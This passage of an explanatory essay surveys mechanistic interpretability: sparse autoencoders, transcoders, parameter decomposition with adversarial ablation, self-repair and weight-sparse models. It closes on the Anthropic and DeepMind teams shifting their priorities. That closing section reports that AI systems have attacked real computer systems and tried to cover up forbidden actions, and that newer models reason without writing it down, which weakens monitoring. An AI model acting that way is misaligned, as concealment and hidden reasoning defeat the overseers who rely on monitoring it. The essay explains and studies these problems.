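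A related problem is *feature splitting*. When researchers enlarge the set of features, a feature for brackets might split into one for brackets in code and another for brackets in prose. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text usually have no good feature for refusing a harmful request, but those trained on chat conversations do.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting values don't find the same features. In one such comparison on Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the features matched. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features were unstable but the spaces they spanned were reproducible. Similarly, two people can use different axes to describe the same floor. So the instability is a good reason to distrust any one list of features, but a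 weaker reason to doubt that the activations have structure.

A more troubling result comes from untrained networks. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. The resulting features scored about as well as those from trained transformers on a standard automated measure of how easy it is to describe what a feature responds to. The word "dog" produces its own pattern of activations even when the weights are random, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" in a network that has learned nothing. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the text rather than the network.

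### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point but not how the network computes later activations from them. A *transcoder* has a similar design, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and is trained to predict that layer's output using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers.

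Researchers can then substitute the transcoder's features for the feed-forward layers while the model processes a particular prompt. If they hold the attention scores fixed, the steps between one feature and the next involve only multiplication and addition. They can then calculate one feature's direct contribution to a later one as the earlier feature's strength times a single number. An *attribution graph* shows the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer. The two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from such a graph.

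The graph also contains *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They make the totals correct, but nobody knows what they do. Because the attention scores are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, so they show some of the model's mechanisms but don't tell us how much of the model works in such an orderly way.

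A failed graph is hard to interpret because the model may have no orderly steps for that prompt, or it may have steps that the transcoder's design cannot express. A transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and works differently inside, so it can produce the same output through steps that the original layer never performs.

### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* splits the original network's weights into a sum of components, so it doesn't need a substitute network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They imagine a network that uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism's weights might be scattered over many units and several layers, but a single pattern of weights across the whole network would still store the fact. Removing that pattern would change the output for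 inputs that require the fact and make no difference otherwise. Such a pattern would have much of the separateness that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought distributed networks lacked.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three very small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these stored five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon network, and the method found a separate component for each feature. The method was too slow and delicate to use on larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works on a small language model.

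They split each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces. A rank-one piece has a direction it reads and a direction it writes. It measures how far the incoming activations **h** point along the reading direction **v**, and adds that amount of the writing direction **u** to the output:

output of one piece = (**v** · **h**) × **u**

The weights from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), triple the strength of red and leave square unchanged. The table shows two of the many ways to split them into such pieces.

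| Split | One piece | The other piece | Pieces needed for a red object that isn't square |
|---|---|---|---|
| By feature | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | One |
| By unit | (2, 1) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 2) | Two |

Both splits add up to the original weights. A red object that isn't square has activations of 0.71 and 0.71. In the split by feature, one piece turns these into 2.13 and 2.13, and the other contributes nothing. In the split by unit, each piece supplies half of the output. If we want to use as few pieces as possible for each input, we should choose the split by feature, and we can make that choice without knowing anything about colours or shapes.

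Bushnaq and colleagues turn this idea into four requirements:

- *Faithfulness to the weights*: the pieces add up to the original weights. A remainder makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- *Minimality*: the network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: weakening or removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
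- *Simplicity*: each piece involves as little machinery as possible.

A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but not always simple enough. Some pieces seemed to combine two unrelated jobs, one for strongly positive readings and one for strongly negative ones. The training therefore adds a penalty on pieces that the network needs often, which makes them more likely to split.

### Trying to break the decomposition

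To apply these requirements, Bushnaq and colleagues train another network to estimate how important each piece is at each token. The estimate, *g*, lies between 0 and 1. They multiply each piece by a number *m* between *g* and 1 and run the model with the altered weights, so a piece with *g* = 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with *g* = 0 can have any strength from none to full. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates to keep the altered model's predictions close to the original's and the estimates as low as possible.

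The phrase "in any combination" matters because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so someone who only switched off all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would count both as irrelevant. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

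The stricter test also rules out components invented only to give the right outputs. Someone could make a separate component for every training text, with weights chosen to give the right output for that text, and add one last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. With only the matching component switched on, every output would be perfect, but the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The stricter test allows the other components to be partly on too, so they would interfere with the output and the decomposition would fail.

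There are too many combinations to test them all, and random ones seldom include the most damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use *adversarial ablation*, which adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, within their permitted ranges, to make the altered model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. Training then changes the pieces to reduce this difference.

### What the pieces of a small language model do

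The model they decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six attention heads in each. They split 24 of its weight matrices into pieces, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 38,900 pieces were available, but training used only about 10,000, and on average 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered at any one token.

When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their available features. The stable count is good evidence that the number of pieces reflects something about the model, rather than just the researcher's choice, as it tends to with sparse autoencoders.

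The reconstruction is less impressive. The original model scores 2.71 on a standard measure of prediction error. The score rises to 2.72 with all the pieces at full strength, and to 2.94 with only the pieces that mattered at each token. The second increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The adversarial results are mixed too. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of attack and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces ruin the output. The researchers suspect that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because an attacker can add up slight interference from many idle pieces. They don't know how much resistance is enough, and this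 is the main weakness in the claim that the pieces are the model's own parts.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token to determine how much attention each earlier token gets. Separate weights produce the queries and keys. The decomposition finds query pieces and key pieces instead of treating heads as the parts. When both pieces in a matching pair respond, they raise the attention between the two tokens.

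In the model's second attention layer, one query piece and one key piece, both active at almost every token, form a working part that favours recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had given them much. Researchers who study heads would call one head in this layer a "previous token head" because it gives most of its attention to the previous token, but the working part also operates in other heads.

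Another pair connects "is" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The pair also often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, so this part carries out a heuristic.

### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces of the model that produce this prediction. Keeping the fewest that still produced "her" left six, in two paths. One path carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

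The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but on their own they give it a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. An accurate account of a calculation shouldn't perform better than the calculation itself. The six pieces do better because they leave out everything in the model that favours other words. When an adversary could adjust the discarded pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

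When the researchers required the explanation to withstand such attacks, it grew to 150 pieces, and even then the probability under attack was 0.443. They did not try to understand all 150. They think the same problem probably affects many earlier studies that found small circuits by switching off everything else. A circuit found this way may be part of the correct explanation but leave out most of it.

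### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece is described correctly, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction, so it would still respond in the same situations, and replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

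The researchers compared the manual edit with a conventional method that trains a small addition to the same weight matrix. With ten training examples, the conventional method disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They also acknowledge that they picked this task because the model has several pieces devoted to emoticons. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people should edit models this way, but it is better evidence that the piece has the job they assigned to it, because they worked out the edit from that description without training anything.

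In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues say that pieces with all four properties would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one first accepts that real networks have such mechanisms. The method assumes that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs and looks for the best division on that basis, so it doesn't establish that the mechanisms exist. Researchers can check the result against a known answer when the network is very small, but with a language model they have to judge by how well the division performs. A poor result could then be due to either the method or the assumption.

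### Self-repair and entangled representations

When a component is ablated, later components tend to compensate for it, which is called *self-repair*. This seems to be one argument against separate parts, because it conflicts with Woodward's condition that it should be possible to change one part without changing how the others behave. Hu and colleagues note that the extent of self-repair varies from input to input.

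Some self-repair happens without any change in the other parts. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before it scores the possible next tokens. Suppose the vector measures 8 in the direction of the right answer and 6 at right angles to it. Its length is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the answer's score after rescaling is 8/10 = 0.8. If removing an attention head reduces the 8 to 4.5, dividing by the old length would give a score of 0.45. But the length is now √(4.5² + 6²) = 7.5, so the score is 4.5/7.5 = 0.6. Rescaling has recovered more than 40% of the loss, although every other component contributes exactly what it did before. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of the self-repair in language models to this rescaling.

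In other cases later components do respond differently, but that isn't evidence against the existence of the ablated part. Kidneys are parts of the body, yet when someone loses one, the other grows and does more of the work.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious difficulty in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Some of these networks came from a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and a program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. The researchers then trained new networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and their pictures looked almost identical to the originals.

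The networks were very different inside. In one network that people had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a single weight mostly distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the second organisation *fractured* and *entangled* because the network handles one thing in several unconnected places and mixes things that ought to be separate. They suggest that large models may have the same defect.

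The experiment shows that a network can produce good output without having orderly parts. It is less clear whether this applies to language models. A network that only draws one skull gains nothing from a separate control for the mouth, because the mouth never moves. A language model has to use the same facts and grammatical rules in endless combinations, so it benefits from handling them separately. Kumar and colleagues also changed weights one at a time. This test can miss separate parts that lie along directions combining several weights, as the example of the two-weight unit that stored two facts showed.

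### Networks trained to have clear parts

Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to make a network's parts easier to find by training it so that its units are active less often. Many of the resulting models performed worse than ordinary ones, and superposition tended to return in places the restriction didn't cover.

Another method gives every unit an imaginary position in space and penalises long connections, so that units that work together end up close to each other. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, report that this made networks more modular with little loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

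Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, forced nearly all the weights of a language model to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The smallest circuits that could do a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One of these tasks is to close a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. A person can follow the whole circuit. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quotation, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines which mark the model writes.

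So a language model can have a few clear parts that together do a task, and gradient descent can produce them when the training method requires them. This refutes the claim that learned knowledge can't take this form, but it doesn't show that ordinary models close quotations the same way. Models trained with this method also need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading chatbot this way soon.

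### Laws of the whole network

Some researchers hope to explain neural networks in the way physicists predict the pressure of a gas, without following individual molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would use basic facts about training to predict overall quantities, such as how much error falls as networks grow.

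One of the regularities it lists, the *edge of stability*, concerns how sharply the error curves around the current weights. Suppose that a single weight is a distance *w* from its best value and that the error is ½*sw*², where *s* measures the curvature. The slope is *sw*, so after one step of gradient descent

new *w* = (1 − step size × *s*) × *w*

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor in brackets is −0.5, and *w* shrinks at every step. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and *w* grows. The boundary is a curvature of 2 divided by the step size, which is 20 here. In many networks, the curvature rises during training until it nears this boundary, then stays close to it. The law describes all of a network's weights with one number, and we can apply it without knowing what any of them do.

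*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares its own project to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expects each to help the other. It also accepts that a useful theory has to leave out most of the detail, but it doesn't conclude that laws of this sort are the right explanation of neural networks and that the search for parts is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather points toward that conclusion.

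Laws about a whole network and accounts of its parts explain different things. A network that had memorised its sums and one that had learned to add would have the same edge of stability if they had the same curvature and step size. Similarly, the gas laws are not evidence against molecules. A law about the whole network would be evidence against working parts only if it explained specific abilities, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, that no division into parts could explain.

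### Why Anthropic no longer aims at a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain a model completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priority to work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and co-authors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

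Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they can often find this out without a complete account of the model.

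Lindsey also writes that a complete account has proved difficult, but that tools for translating internal activity into text have made good progress. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

These are reasons to think that a full explanation is impractical at present, but they don't imply that the parts are absent. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model, thousands of times smaller than leading models. It needs about 205 pieces at each token, so a text of 500 tokens involves more than 100,000 uses of a piece. Even if every piece had a clear function, someone who spent one minute on each use would need about 1,700 hours to work through a single page.

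Researchers would have evidence that the parts are absent if, however they divided the weights, nearly every piece mattered for nearly every input, or removing the pieces that seemed not to matter always spoiled the result. The small model falls between the extremes. About 2% of its pieces roughly reproduce its behaviour at any one token, and many random changes to the rest do little harm, but an adversary can still ruin the output by adjusting pieces that were supposed not to matter. Nobody has published a comparable test of a leading model.
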